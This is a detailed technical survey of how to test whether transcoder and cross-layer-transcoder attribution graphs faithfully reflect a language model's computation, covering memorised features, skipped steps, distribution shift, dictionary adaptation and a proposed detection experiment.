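Every transcoder contributes to the final output, so a single comparison of outputs doesn't show where the failure is. Replacing only some of the layers can narrow it down. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* reports tests that replaced the first k layers, the last k layers or just one layer with adapters trained to imitate the reasoning model's layers. Replacing a subset of layers always gave a lower KL than replacing all of them. Training the adapters without one part of the objective left the error in the internal activations low but substantially raised the KL from partial replacement. Partial replacement can thus reveal problems that a check of the activations misses.

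For one prompt, a researcher could replace the first layer, then the first two, and so on until the answer changes. The last layer replaced may not be the only cause, since errors from earlier layers may already have narrowed the gap between the two most likely tokens.

It is also important to separate the transcoders' own errors from the drift they cause in later layers. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) distinguishes three ways to run the replacement test:

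| Version | MLPs replaced | Input to each transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Error-propagating | All | The altered residual stream |
| Clean-input | All | The original model's residual stream |
| Single-layer | One at a time | The original model's residual stream |

The three versions would give similar results if the transcoders reproduced the MLPs perfectly. The 50% match comes from the error-propagating version, but an attribution graph is closer to the clean-input version.

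Running both versions on a suspicious prompt would therefore help explain a mismatch. If KL is high when errors propagate but normal with clean inputs, the main problem is drift, and the graph may be fine. If KL is unusually high compared with reference prompts even with clean inputs, the transcoders are missing something important in this prompt's activations. The single-layer version can then show which MLPs the transcoders imitate worst.

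## Can a prompt pass these checks and still yield a wrong graph?

Every check so far measures how well the transcoders reproduce the original model's activations or output. But a transcoder can produce the right output by a different method from the MLP it imitates, just as one person can work out a product by long multiplication and another can remember it from a table. The scores can then be good even though the graph describes the transcoder's method instead of the model's.

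Mechanistic faithfulness means that a transcoder computes its output the same way the MLP does. Researchers usually measure it by changing something and checking whether the two respond alike. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, argues that the move from SAEs to transcoders made unfaithfulness a much more serious concern. An accurate SAE with understandable features is unlikely to mislead researchers about what an activation contains, but a transcoder can be accurate on its training text while using a different mechanism from the MLP. This difference is limited because each transcoder has to produce the right values after a single layer.

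### A transcoder that memorises an input

Olah demonstrates the problem with a small network whose mechanism is known. It takes a list of numbers and returns the absolute value of each:

y(i) = ReLU(x(i)) + ReLU(−x(i))

In the training data, each input is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data learns almost exactly the right features, one for each sign of each input.

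Olah then made one example, p, account for about 5% of the training data. It has a 1 in the first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder learned an extra feature that recognises p and outputs p:

contribution to y = p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

The original network does not treat p specially, so the transcoder memorised something that the network did not. The sparsity penalty favours the memorised solution because that solution needs only one active feature on p, while the correct one needs three. Olah found that such features appeared when the repetition and the penalty were together strong enough.

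To see what this would do to a graph, take λ = 1 and b = 2, and suppose that no other feature is active. On p, the feature's activation is 3 − 2 = 1 and the output is exactly right. Raising the first input from 1 to 1.1 exposes the difference:

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both networks on p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Original network, first input raised | 1.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Transcoder, first input raised | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

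A graph for p would trace each output back to all three inputs equally, although only one matters. Yet the reconstruction error and the error share are zero, the outputs agree, and the feature count is lower than for the correct solution.

This failure has nothing to do with distribution shift, since p is the most familiar input in the training data. In a language model, the risk may be greatest for text that the transcoder saw many times, such as software licences and famous quotations. (A memorised feature would be correct if the language model had memorised the passage too.)

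The difference in the last two rows shows up in the layer's Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the three inputs in the example, the original network's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the transcoder's has ones everywhere. Their cosine similarity is 0.58. When Olah penalised the difference between the Jacobians during training, the memorised feature disappeared, although some other features stayed slightly distorted. Olah calls the work very preliminary, and a toy problem can't show how often real transcoders learn such features.

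### How faithful are real transcoders?

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 between the Jacobians of a Gemma Scope transcoder and the original MLP in Gemma 3 4B. Nearly all of that similarity came from "neuron features", each of which closely copies a single neuron of the MLP. The remaining features alone reached only about 0.05.

A transcoder can have a similarity of 0.3 without using the wrong mechanism. If an MLP's Jacobian had 1,000 equally strong directions and a transcoder copied 90 of them perfectly and ignored the rest, the similarity would be √(90/1000), or 0.3. Olah also doesn't expect or want a perfect match, because neurons that serve several concepts at once add irrelevant detail to the Jacobian. The 0.05 is more concerning, because those other features are active and contribute to the reconstruction.

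The other features also depend more on chance. The researchers trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In nearly every configuration, most of the features that appeared in both were neuron features. With a million features per transcoder, only about 22,000 had a close match in the other run. A graph built mainly from unmatched features might therefore look quite different with a retrained transcoder, even if both graphs had good scores. Neuron features are common in late layers and rare in early ones, so the early part of a graph may be less reliable.

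Larger dictionaries may not help. In tests on the 18-layer model, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues found in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* that the Jacobian similarity of transcoders seemed to fall as the dictionaries grew. They also describe a case where transcoders probably use a different mechanism from the model's. Transcoders represent addition with many "lookup table" features, such as one for sums in which 6 + 9 gives a last digit of 5. Other research suggests that language models arrange numbers geometrically and add them with simple transformations. The lookup table misses this geometric structure, even though it gives the right digit for every sum it covers.

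A more direct test requires a language model whose true units are known. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on TinyStories in which exactly 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP are active on any token, so each MLP's output is a sum of eight known vectors. They gave a transcoder the same number of features and the same limit of eight active per token, so it could have copied the MLP exactly.

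The transcoder's normalized error was 0.01, but the average cosine similarity between a neuron's true output vector and the closest feature's was 0.709, an angle of about 45 degrees. An SAE did worse on both measures, with a similarity of 0.465 and an error of 0.038. Some of the mismatch may come from neurons that rarely fire, because they count as much as common ones in this average but hardly affect the error. Even so, an error of 1% doesn't guarantee that the features match the model's own units.

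### Do cross-layer transcoders skip steps?

CLTs can also depart from the model's own mechanism because their features write to later layers. An early feature can supply a result that the model computes later from intermediate steps.

The training objective may favour this shortcut. Ameisen and colleagues penalise each active feature according to its activation and the length of its concatenated decoder vectors. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the concatenated vector has a length of √4 = 2. Four separate features that each write a vector of length 1 to one layer have a total length of 4. Once an early feature is active, letting it write to more layers therefore adds little to the penalty, and the CLT can avoid the penalty for activating separate features in those layers.

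A small network built by hand shows the result. It has four inputs, a, b, c and d, and computes

(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

where XOR is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer computes the XORs and the second combines them. Researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. With enough sparsity pressure, it reconstructed both layers perfectly without ever activating a second-layer feature. Its first-layer features worked as a lookup table and wrote the final answer directly. PLTs trained on the same network kept the two steps.

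Evidence from language models is similar but less conclusive. A CLT for GPT-2 small had over three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while jointly trained PLTs had similar numbers in every layer. On Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contribution to the top output came from the first two layers of the CLT, but with PLTs it was spread fairly evenly across the layers.

PLTs and CLTs can support opposite explanations of the same prediction. When Gemma 2 2B continues the MIT software licence with "sell", the PLT graph includes general features for lists of present-tense verbs. The CLT graph connects the answer mainly to features for individual tokens, which suggests pure memorisation. The verb features fired on 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and on none of 20 controls, and weakening them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling". They therefore seem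 to be a real step that is missing from the CLT graph.

There are several objections to this argument:

- **The CLT's answers are correct.** If a CLT is right on every input, the missing step may not matter. On this view, a researcher should try inputs other than the original 16, such as fractions, and look for wrong predictions. The reply is that two methods can agree on every input, and a person who wants to know whether a model reasons or memorises still needs the right one.
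- **The licence example may be a single miss.** A CLT could lack one useful feature without any general tendency to skip steps. More cases would be needed to settle this. It is also possible that the model really did memorise the licence and the PLT graph is the misleading one.
- **The penalty may not be the main cause.** Penalising each layer's decoder separately should remove the discount. In an informal attempt with CLTs for Qwen 3, this made little difference to how the active features were spread across the layers.

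*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* adds preliminary evidence from two open CLTs. The more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues also acknowledge the risk. Their PLT graph for the Copenhagen analogy shows Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other over several layers, but the CLT graph doesn't show this exchange.

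Skipped steps shorten the paths, which can raise the replacement score, so a high score doesn't rule them out. Tracing the same prompt with PLTs is a useful second check, especially for finding out whether the model used an intermediate step.

### When the model uses different directions

All of these problems can arise on familiar text. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* that an unfamiliar kind of text adds another problem by rotating the main directions of a model's activations away from those that the dictionary covers best.

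Their method starts from the second-moment matrix of the activations h that the dictionary reconstructs:

M = average of h hᵀ

The r leading eigenvectors of M are the directions that contain the most activation energy, and together they span the active subspace. Let Π(new) be the projection onto this subspace for the unfamiliar text, and Π(train) the one for the training text. Π(dec) is the projection onto the r strongest directions of the dictionary's decoder. The faithfulness gap is

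Δ = ‖Π(new) − Π(dec)‖

where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The gap is 0 if the subspaces coincide and √(2r) if they are at right angles.

Lim and colleagues prove two bounds. One limits how far a given shift can rotate the active subspace:

‖Π(new) − Π(train)‖ ≤ (2 / γ(train)) × ‖M(new) − M(train)‖

Here γ is the difference between the r-th and (r+1)-th eigenvalues. If γ is small, the boundary of the active subspace is poorly defined, and even a slight shift could rotate the subspace a lot. The bound applies to the dictionary's own gap only if the dictionary matches the training text's active subspace. Otherwise, the existing mismatch must be added to the bound.

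The other bound connects the gap to the activation energy that is lost when activations are projected onto the dictionary's subspace:

(γ(new) / 2) Δ² ≤ excess loss ≤ ((λ(max) − λ(min)) / 2) Δ²

The excess loss is the loss beyond that of the best possible subspace with r dimensions, and λ(max) and λ(min) are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of M(new). Any gap adds loss, and the added loss grows roughly with the square of the gap. Suppose r = 1, the dictionary covers one direction, and all the new activations lie along another direction 30 degrees away, with an average energy of 1. Then Δ² is 0.5, both limits equal 0.25, and a quarter of the energy is lost.

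These bounds apply to a simplified dictionary. The GPT-2 transcoder has 24,576 features in a 768-dimensional space, so its features may well span every direction. The gap concerns only the r directions that the decoder emphasises most, and a transcoder could still reconstruct activations outside them.

### Tests on three kinds of text

Lim and colleagues trained transcoders and SAEs on one layer each of GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B, then tested them on financial filings, prompts designed to make models hallucinate, and web text from after each model's training cutoff.

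They also developed a way to adapt a dictionary to new text without retraining it. The encoder stays fixed, so the same features fire with the same strengths. The method rotates the decoder onto the new active subspace, then refits it to reconstruct the new activations, with penalties that limit how far it moves. The adaptation took under three seconds per model.

To measure causal faithfulness, they removed the 32 most important features and recorded the fall in the correct token's logit, as a share of the fall when all features were removed. These are the results for transcoders, with gaps measured at r = 64, where the maximum is 11.31:

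| Model | Text | Gap | Causal score, original | Causal score, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | Held-out training text | 5.89 | 1.011 | 1.109 |
| GPT-2 Small | Newer web text | 6.17 | 1.017 | 1.494 |
| GPT-2 Small | Financial filings | 9.79 | 1.025 | 1.618 |
| GPT-2 Small | Hallucination prompts | 9.97 | 0.737 | 0.963 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Held-out training text | 7.73 | 0.746 | 0.820 |
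| Pythia-1.4B | Newer web text | 8.72 | 1.091 | 1.354 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Financial filings | 10.75 | 0.828 | 1.652 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Hallucination prompts | 10.46 | 1.021 | 1.693 |

As the theory predicts, the gap was only slightly larger on newer web text but close to its maximum on the filings and hallucination prompts. The contrast was much weaker for SAEs, because their gap was already 9.8–10.0 on training text.

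Adaptation raised the causal score in every row and usually did better than methods that required further training on millions of tokens. Replacing the true activations with the reconstruction also harmed the model's predictions less after adaptation. On GPT-2 with hallucination prompts, the change in loss fell from 0.0473 to 0.0014.

The table is weaker evidence that distribution shift makes explanations unfaithful. The original transcoder's causal score fell clearly below its level on training text in only one of the six unfamiliar settings, and it was above that level in all three Pythia settings. Adaptation also helped on held-out training text, so an improvement after adaptation doesn't prove a shift.

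The causal score is also limited because it compares the most important features with the transcoder's full reconstruction, not with the original MLP. A score above 1 means that the features left in place push against the correct token overall, so a score of 1.6 isn't obviously more faithful than 1.0.

### The same features, pointing the other way

In a case study on GPT-2, Lim and colleagues examined a prompt whose next word should be "American". For three features, they calculated how much each directly raised the logits of 20 nationality words compared with 10 unrelated words. Together, the features scored −0.55 with the original decoder, meaning they promoted the nationality words less than the unrelated ones, and +1.39 with the adapted decoder.

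The activations were identical in both cases, so no measure based on which features fire, how many fire or how rare they are could have detected the difference. In an attribution graph, the edges from these features to "American" could have the wrong sign. The error node would then have to compensate, so the error measures might still reveal the problem.

The example is probably not typical, because Lim and colleagues chose the three features by their effect under the adapted decoder. In a broader test, they chose features using the original decoder on familiar text, then evaluated them on new hallucination prompts. The nationality features scored an average of 1.31 with the original decoder and 1.39 with the adapted one. Their effect kept the same direction in 94.4% of cases, so complete reversals seem uncommon.

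### Closing the gap can make things worse

Lim and colleagues also tried each step of the adaptation separately, on GPT-2 with hallucination prompts and r = 32:

| Decoder | Faithfulness gap | Causal score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.63 | 0.74 |
| Refitted only | 5.88 | 0.85 |
| Rotated and refitted | 1.59 | 0.96 |
| Rotated only | 0 | 0.44 |

Rotation alone closed the gap completely but lowered the causal score from 0.74 to 0.44. A decoder can cover the right subspace while its individual features point in the wrong directions within it. The gap is therefore a plausible cause of unfaithfulness, but a small gap doesn't show that the features explain the output.

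Adaptation isn't a check for a single prompt either. Lim and colleagues estimated the new subspace from about 2,048 activations, but a 20-token prompt provides only 20 per layer, too few to determine 64 directions. A researcher would need a collection of similar prompts, and the result would describe that kind of text in general. Adapting to such a collection could also help find the cause of a large error.

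### Testing a graph by perturbing the model

The most direct check is to change a feature inside the original model and see whether the effects match the graph. The rank correlation of 0.72 between influence and measured effect came from a test of this kind.

Ameisen and colleagues also ran a stricter test that compares whole activations. They made the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model, then compared how the two responded at each later layer. One layer after the change, the cosine similarity between the responses was about 0.8 and the normalized squared error was about 0.4. Agreement declined with each further layer, and the size of the response became less accurate than its direction. A graph may therefore describe short chains of features fairly well and long ones poorly.

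Neither test resolves this question for unfamiliar prompts, because Ameisen and colleagues don't report separate results for familiar and unfamiliar ones. They describe some of the changes, which pushed activations in random directions, as "off-distribution", but the term refers to the altered activations, not the text. The 0.72 and 0.8 can serve as rough expectations for the 18-layer model's CLT, but a researcher would have to repeat the test on the prompt in question.

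Some predictions are almost certain to succeed, so the choice of what to measure matters. In the path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin", suppressing "Dallas" with attention fixed will reduce "Texas" almost automatically, because the method calculated that edge from the same weights. The real test is whether "say Austin" and the output also fall.

The same applies to the memorised feature in Olah's example. Removing its contribution from the original network's output would lower all three outputs, as the graph predicts. Only changing the inputs shows that the original network processes each one separately.

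Strong interventions are also weaker evidence. Ameisen and colleagues often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal activation before the output changed much, and they usually chose the layer where the effect was largest. In the acronym example, suppressing the "say _A" features had little effect at a strength of −1 but a visible one at −5. It makes sense to fix the strength and layer on reference prompts before testing a suspicious prompt, because this leaves less freedom to search for a setting that works.

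### What fixed attention leaves out

A graph can have very little error and still miss the mechanism, because it takes the attention patterns as given. It shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model attended to those tokens.

Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph for its answer, "B", mainly contains a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". This is accurate but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. They then found features that seemed to mark the correct option, and interventions showed that these were important. These features probably guided the model's attention, although Ameisen and colleagues call much of this explanation conjecture.

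Simple repetition causes the same problem. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", the graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not that the model attended to that earlier word because it followed "Aunt".

The error scores can't detect when a graph omits how the model chose where to attend, because that choice isn't part of the influence they divide up. Copying a word through attention may even produce a high replacement score, since much of the path bypasses the MLPs. The stricter perturbation test can't detect the omission either, because Ameisen and colleagues froze attention in both models. A better test is to suppress a feature in the original model twice, once with attention fixed and once with attention free to change. If the answer changes only in the second case, the feature probably works by directing attention, and the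 graph omits that step.

A standard graph also includes only active features, so it can miss part of the explanation for an output. In Haiku, for example, other features suppress the "can't answer" features when the prompt contains a familiar name, which helps explain why the model answers. Ameisen and colleagues found these inactive features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". Comparing an unfamiliar prompt with a familiar version of it could likewise reveal an important feature that only the familiar version activates.

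## Which measures tell an unfamiliar prompt from a merely difficult one?

A transcoder may score badly on a prompt because the prompt is unlike its training text, because the prompt is very long or hard for the model, or because the transcoder does badly on everything. You can't tell which from the score alone, and the remedies differ. Training on more suitable text can reduce distribution shift, but it won't help much with a question that takes the model many steps to answer.

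### Other causes of a bad score

On every prompt, a small or very sparse dictionary raises reconstruction error, lowers the replacement score and makes the replacement model match the original less often. Architecture also shifts the replacement score across all prompts. Comparing a prompt with reference prompts removes most of these effects.

Small dictionaries have the most trouble with rare concepts. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane et al., 2024) cites earlier work showing that SAEs represent a concept better if it is common in their training text, and that rarer concepts need larger SAEs. An ordinary news article might mention an obscure disease for which the dictionary has no feature. Reconstruction error is then high at one or two tokens, while the prompt's average barely changes. If a broader feature for illness fires instead, the error may look normal even at those tokens.

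Prompt length mainly affects the number of distinct features and the error share. The error share rises if the graph exceeds its node limit. Reconstruction error and feature density can also rise at positions beyond those in the training passages. Lindsey and colleagues list graphs for prompts of thousands of tokens as an open question, so there is little evidence of what scores are normal at that length.

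A dictionary made for a base model may also behave differently on a finetuned version. To separate this effect from that of new text, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, trained TopK SAEs on general text at three layers of six base models. Switching from that text to chats raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and also replacing the base model with its chat version added only 2–3%.

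The active features changed much more than the error did. On 13–17% of tokens, depending on the layer, the two versions of the model had noticeably different activations for the same text. On those tokens, the features active in both versions made up only 10–50% of the features active in either. Each token has exactly 100 active features, so the two versions shared between 18 and 67 of them. A measure based on which features are active could therefore change a lot after finetuning, even though reconstruction error hardly changed and the feature count is fixed. To avoid blaming the prompt for the effects of finetuning, a researcher should also run the reference prompts through the finetuned model.

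Difficulty can lower the replacement score even if the transcoder works as well as usual, because a question with more intermediate steps tends to have longer paths. In the relation error share = (1 − completeness) × L, this raises L, the average number of steps in a backward walk. In this invented example, a difficult prompt and an unfamiliar one get the same replacement score:

| | Ordinary | Difficult | Unfamiliar |
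|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Average steps, L | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Error share | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Replacement score | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Dividing the error share by 1 − completeness gives L, so a researcher can check whether longer paths or more error per step lowered the score. Real prompts probably won't separate neatly into difficult and unfamiliar, since a prompt can be both. An unfamiliar prompt may also have a smaller L because errors end walks early. Difficult prompts tend to leave the model uncertain, which reduces replacement-model agreement.

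### When the measures disagree

If all the measures recorded the same underlying quality, researchers could simply use the cheapest one. Experiments that changed the transcoders and kept the model fixed show that they don't. Lindsey and colleagues finetuned a set of skip transcoders for GPT-2 so that the replacement model's predictions would better match the original's:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
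| KL divergence | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Unexplained variance | 0.226 | 0.23 |
| Replacement score | 0.723 | 0.705 |

After the finetuning, KL was 39% lower, reconstruction error was about the same and the replacement score was slightly worse. Lindsey and colleagues suggest they may have given reconstruction too little weight. Another plausible explanation is that the transcoders learned to compensate for each other's errors. This would improve the final prediction without making any single layer more accurate, so it wouldn't help an attribution graph.

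*Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* uses a "bridging loss" that discourages this kind of compensation. During training, activations from one model pass through the remaining layers of the other, and the loss penalises any difference in the output. Each layer then has to work with both original and replaced layers.

Reconstruction and the replacement score gave conflicting results for skip connections. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, found that adding skip connections improved reconstruction. On Pythia-160M with 32 active features, swapping in an ordinary transcoder raised the model's prediction loss by 1.23%, compared with 0.73% for a skip transcoder. They did not test circuits but expected them to improve as well. In GPT-2 tests by Lindsey and colleagues, however, the replacement score didn't improve. On Llama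 3.2 1B, skip connections helped overall, but the replacement score was lower than that of an ordinary transcoder with the same reconstruction error.

Within one architecture, Lindsey and colleagues found that reconstruction error and replacement score were highly correlated across dictionaries, and that dictionaries with lower error tended to have higher replacement scores. But they averaged each dictionary's scores over many prompts, so the correlation doesn't show that, for a single dictionary, the prompts with the lowest error have the best graphs. Reconstruction error takes less compute, but it may not be a good substitute for replacement score when comparing prompts. For example, an error on a token that doesn't affect the output raises reconstruction error without changing the replacement score.

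### Does the training text itself matter?

All of this would be academic if dictionaries worked equally well on any text. The clearest early evidence that they don't comes from SAEs. Kissane and colleagues trained two SAEs on the same layer of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, each with 32,768 features and 400 million tokens of training text. One used the Pile and the other used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Both had the same settings and the same chat formatting. Kissane and colleagues then tested each SAE on both kinds of text:

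| SAE's training text | Test text | Active features | Unexplained variance | Increase in prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 19.2% | 0.280 |
| Pile | Chats | 75 | 24.6% | 0.502 |
| Chats | Chats | 57 | 18.8% | 0.390 |
| Chats | Pile | 71 | 25.9% | 0.616 |

The design makes it possible to separate unfamiliarity from difficulty. If chats were simply harder to represent, both SAEs would do worse on them. Instead, each did worse on the text it hadn't seen. With E(a, b) as the score of the SAE trained on a and tested on b, the average effect of a mismatch is

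½ [E(Pile, chats) + E(chats, Pile) − E(Pile, Pile) − E(chats, chats)]

Differences in the SAEs' overall quality or the texts' difficulty cancel out. The mismatch added 13 active features per token, 6.2 percentage points of unexplained variance and 0.22 to the prediction loss. Error, feature count and output agreement therefore all changed with distribution shift in this experiment. But these effects are averages over 20 passages of 2,048 tokens, and a short prompt's error could easily differ from the average by more than 6 points for other reasons.

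The averages also understate how poorly the Pile SAE represented some concepts. Kissane and colleagues looked at the "refusal direction", the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. It took more than 32 features from the Pile SAE to reconstruct this direction better than a single feature from the chat SAE. The closest Pile feature seemed to respond to any mention of harm, whereas the chat feature fired mostly at the end of harmful requests. A graph built from the Pile features could therefore be readable but fail to distinguish harmful requests from other mentions of harm.

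Kissane and colleagues also trained SAEs on the base model's activations. The one trained on chats captured the refusal direction better than an SAE trained on the chat model's activations from the Pile, so the text mattered more than the version of the model. Galichin and colleagues likewise found that switching models had the smaller effect. But the error of their Qwen SAEs hardly rose on chats, even though those SAEs had also trained only on general text. They attribute this to the many conversations in the Qwen base models' own training data. Some of the extra error in the other models may therefore have come from text that was unfamiliar to the base model as well as to the SAE.

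The original *Gemma Scope* SAEs for chat models were trained on pretraining text formatted as user prompts, without real model replies. In work reported in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained new SAEs on chat data and also finetuned the old ones; the two methods gave similar results. The researchers then tested how well single features could detect harmful requests, including requests disguised by unfamiliar jailbreaks. Chat training closed only about half the gap between these features and a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations.

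They also trained probes on the SAEs' reconstructions to measure how much useful information was missing. On the unfamiliar test set, these probes scored 0.048 lower than probes trained on the true activations. With an SAE finetuned on chat data, the gap was 0.039, only about a fifth smaller. Much of what an SAE misses may therefore have little to do with its training text.

There is less evidence about transcoders. The closest work is by Lim and colleagues (2026), but their results describe whole datasets, so they don't show whether any score would have identified an individual unfamiliar prompt.

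### What image-model detectors add

Research on image classifiers has gone further in testing detectors on labelled examples. The SAE-based detectors in this research compare an image's active features with a typical pattern and do not use reconstruction error. In *Sparsity as a Key*, Oh, Shin and Kim (2026) trained a TopK SAE on a vision transformer's summary of each image and recorded the average feature activations for every class. To score a new image, they take the 15% of features most active for the predicted class and convert each activation to a share of the total. The score is the KL divergence between the image's shares and those of the class average.

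Unfamiliar images still activated many of the predicted class's features, but more weakly and more evenly than familiar images did. The score responds only to the evenness, so if every feature fired at half its usual strength, the shares would stay the same and the score would be zero.

An image detector's false acceptance rate is often more informative than its AUC. The researcher sets a cutoff that accepts 95% of familiar images, then counts how many unfamiliar ones it also accepts. By this measure, Oh and colleagues missed an average of 41.0% of unfamiliar images, slightly fewer than the best of twelve other methods (43.4%). Results for particular kinds of images varied enormously, as they did for the similar method by Karmacharya and colleagues:

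| Unfamiliar images | Missed by Karmacharya and colleagues | Missed by Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard (close to familiar categories) | 83.8% | 82.4% |
| NINCO (close to familiar categories) | 47.8% | 48.1% |
| OpenImage-O | 26.9% | 26.0% |
| iNaturalist | 15.2% | 17.8% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 3.5% | – |

*Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) explains why the first two sets are so hard. Images from nearby categories activate the predicted class's features much as familiar images do. Individual patterns are also noisy. With 32 active features per image, two images of the same class shared only about five. Shin and Kim instead chose 16 features for each class in advance and measured how far an image lay from the class average along those features' directions. Adding this distance to 18 existing detectors on seven image models improved the AUC for nearby categories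 in all 126 combinations. The gains were small for the better detectors. On a vision transformer, one of the strongest rose from 0.799 to 0.811.

If language works similarly, the typos and random tokens in the text experiments correspond to handwritten digits. A detector that catches nearly every misspelled story could then miss most prompts that are unfamiliar only in their subject.

Karmacharya and colleagues also gave each feature a written label and asked a vision-language model whether the labels of the most active features fitted the image. The labels fitted familiar images more often than unfamiliar ones, especially in later layers. A researcher could easily do the same with the most influential features in an attribution graph. A mismatch might resemble a result from Kissane and colleagues, in which one of the three Pile features that best separated harmful from harmless requests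 fired on line breaks, often in text about chemistry. This check doesn't require measuring reconstruction error, but it depends on accurate labels and can't detect a feature that is merely too broad.

### Isolating the cause

Several things can affect each measure, so the most useful tests change one thing at a time. The easiest is to rewrite the prompt in familiar wording without changing its content, for example by replacing legal jargon with everyday words. The new version should have the same answer, about the same length and the same number of reasoning steps. If the extra error disappears, the wording probably caused it. If it remains, the subject or the difficulty is a more likely cause.

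Making several familiar versions helps, because scores also vary between harmless rewordings. A fall in the score counts only if it exceeds that variation. The test can't show whether the fall comes from the dictionary or the original model, because familiar wording is usually easier for both. If the model's answer or confidence also changes, the model may have processed the two versions differently.

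To hold the model's behaviour fixed, a researcher can trace the same prompt with two dictionaries that differ only in their training text, and compare each dictionary's scores with its own reference scores. If only the dictionary that wasn't trained on similar text does badly, distribution shift is the likely cause. If both do badly, the prompt may require computation that sparse features describe poorly on any text.

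Random variation is a serious problem for this comparison. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that two SAEs for Llama 3 8B, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, shared only 30% of their features. Training one dictionary on each kind of text and comparing their individual features would therefore be close to meaningless. Scores may be more stable than features, but a researcher should still train at least two dictionaries on each kind of text, using different random seeds, and check that scores differ more between texts than between seeds.

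That is feasible for small models. Draye and colleagues trained a CLT with 65,536 features per layer for Llama-3.2-1B on 300 million tokens, which took 17 hours on a machine with eight GPUs. Training four CLTs like this would take just under three days.

Adapting an existing dictionary is quicker. The researcher collects text similar to the prompt, adapts the dictionary to part of it and checks whether the error falls on the rest. Refitting only the decoder took Lim and colleagues seconds. Finetuning the whole dictionary takes longer but can also change what the features respond to. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports finetuning a CLT to compare models. Adaptation can improve scores even without a shift, so the researcher should also adapt another copy to the same amount of familiar text as a control. Only the additional improvement on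 the new text points to distribution shift. A lack of improvement is harder to interpret, because the adaptation may have been too limited to add the missing features.

If the cause is finetuning of the language model, the researcher may not need a new dictionary for the whole model. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* keeps the base model's MLPs and trains transcoders only on the difference from finetuning. These adapters averaged 0.1–10 active features per token in each layer, compared with 20–200 for typical transcoders. The paper then uses attribution graphs to trace words such as "wait" in the reasoning model's output to 2.4% of the adapter features. The graphs explain what finetuning added, but not the base model's own computation.

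### A detection test for graph scores

There seems to be no published study that tests replacement or completeness scores as detectors on prompts labelled familiar or unfamiliar. The image studies provide a good template, and the experiment by Kissane and colleagues suggests how to obtain labels that don't depend on anyone's judgement:

1. Choose an open model trained on two kinds of text, such as web pages and chats. Train three CLTs on each kind, with the same settings but different random seeds.
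2. Collect 200 new prompts of each kind, matched for length and for the model's confidence in its answer. Include some that require several reasoning steps.
3. Score all 400 prompts with all six dictionaries, using unpruned graphs, and record the cheaper measures as well.
4. For each dictionary and measure, compute the AUC for separating the kind of text it trained on from the other kind.

A chat prompt is then unfamiliar to one group of dictionaries and familiar to the other, which controls for difficulty. If chats had worse scores than web pages with every dictionary, a measure might seem to detect unfamiliar prompts with an AUC of 0.8 on the web dictionaries. But its AUC on the chat dictionaries would be 0.2, because the familiar chats would have the worse scores there too. The average would be 0.5, which is chance. A measure can average above 0.5 only if it responds to the match between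 text and dictionary.

The study should also compare unfamiliar prompts with the most difficult quarter of familiar ones, because a researcher with a bad graph needs to tell these two apart. An AUC alone could be misleading. On NINCO, Karmacharya and colleagues had an AUC of 0.873 but still missed nearly half of the unfamiliar images. A useful second result would be the share of unfamiliar prompts missed at a cutoff that accepts 95% of familiar ones.

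With 200 prompts in each group, the margin of error for an AUC of 0.75 would be about ±0.05, which is small enough to identify a useful detector but not to rank two similar ones. Testing all six dictionaries would require 2,400 graphs. Tracing them would take 160 hours at the four minutes per graph that Mao and colleagues report for Qwen-3 8B, and a smaller model should need less. An unfamiliar prompt can still have an accurate graph, so the next step would be to perturb features on some of the prompts and check whether the graphs with bad scores are also less accurate.

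### How the measures compare

Until someone runs such a test, the ratings below are based mostly on results from SAEs and image models. "Evidence" means evidence that the measure detects distribution shift, not that it is useful for judging a graph.

| Measure | Evidence | Cost for one prompt | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error share or replacement score | Weak: individual examples, no detection test | A full graph | Number of steps in the computation |
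| Completeness | Weak: no detection test | A full graph | Varies little, even between good and bad dictionaries |
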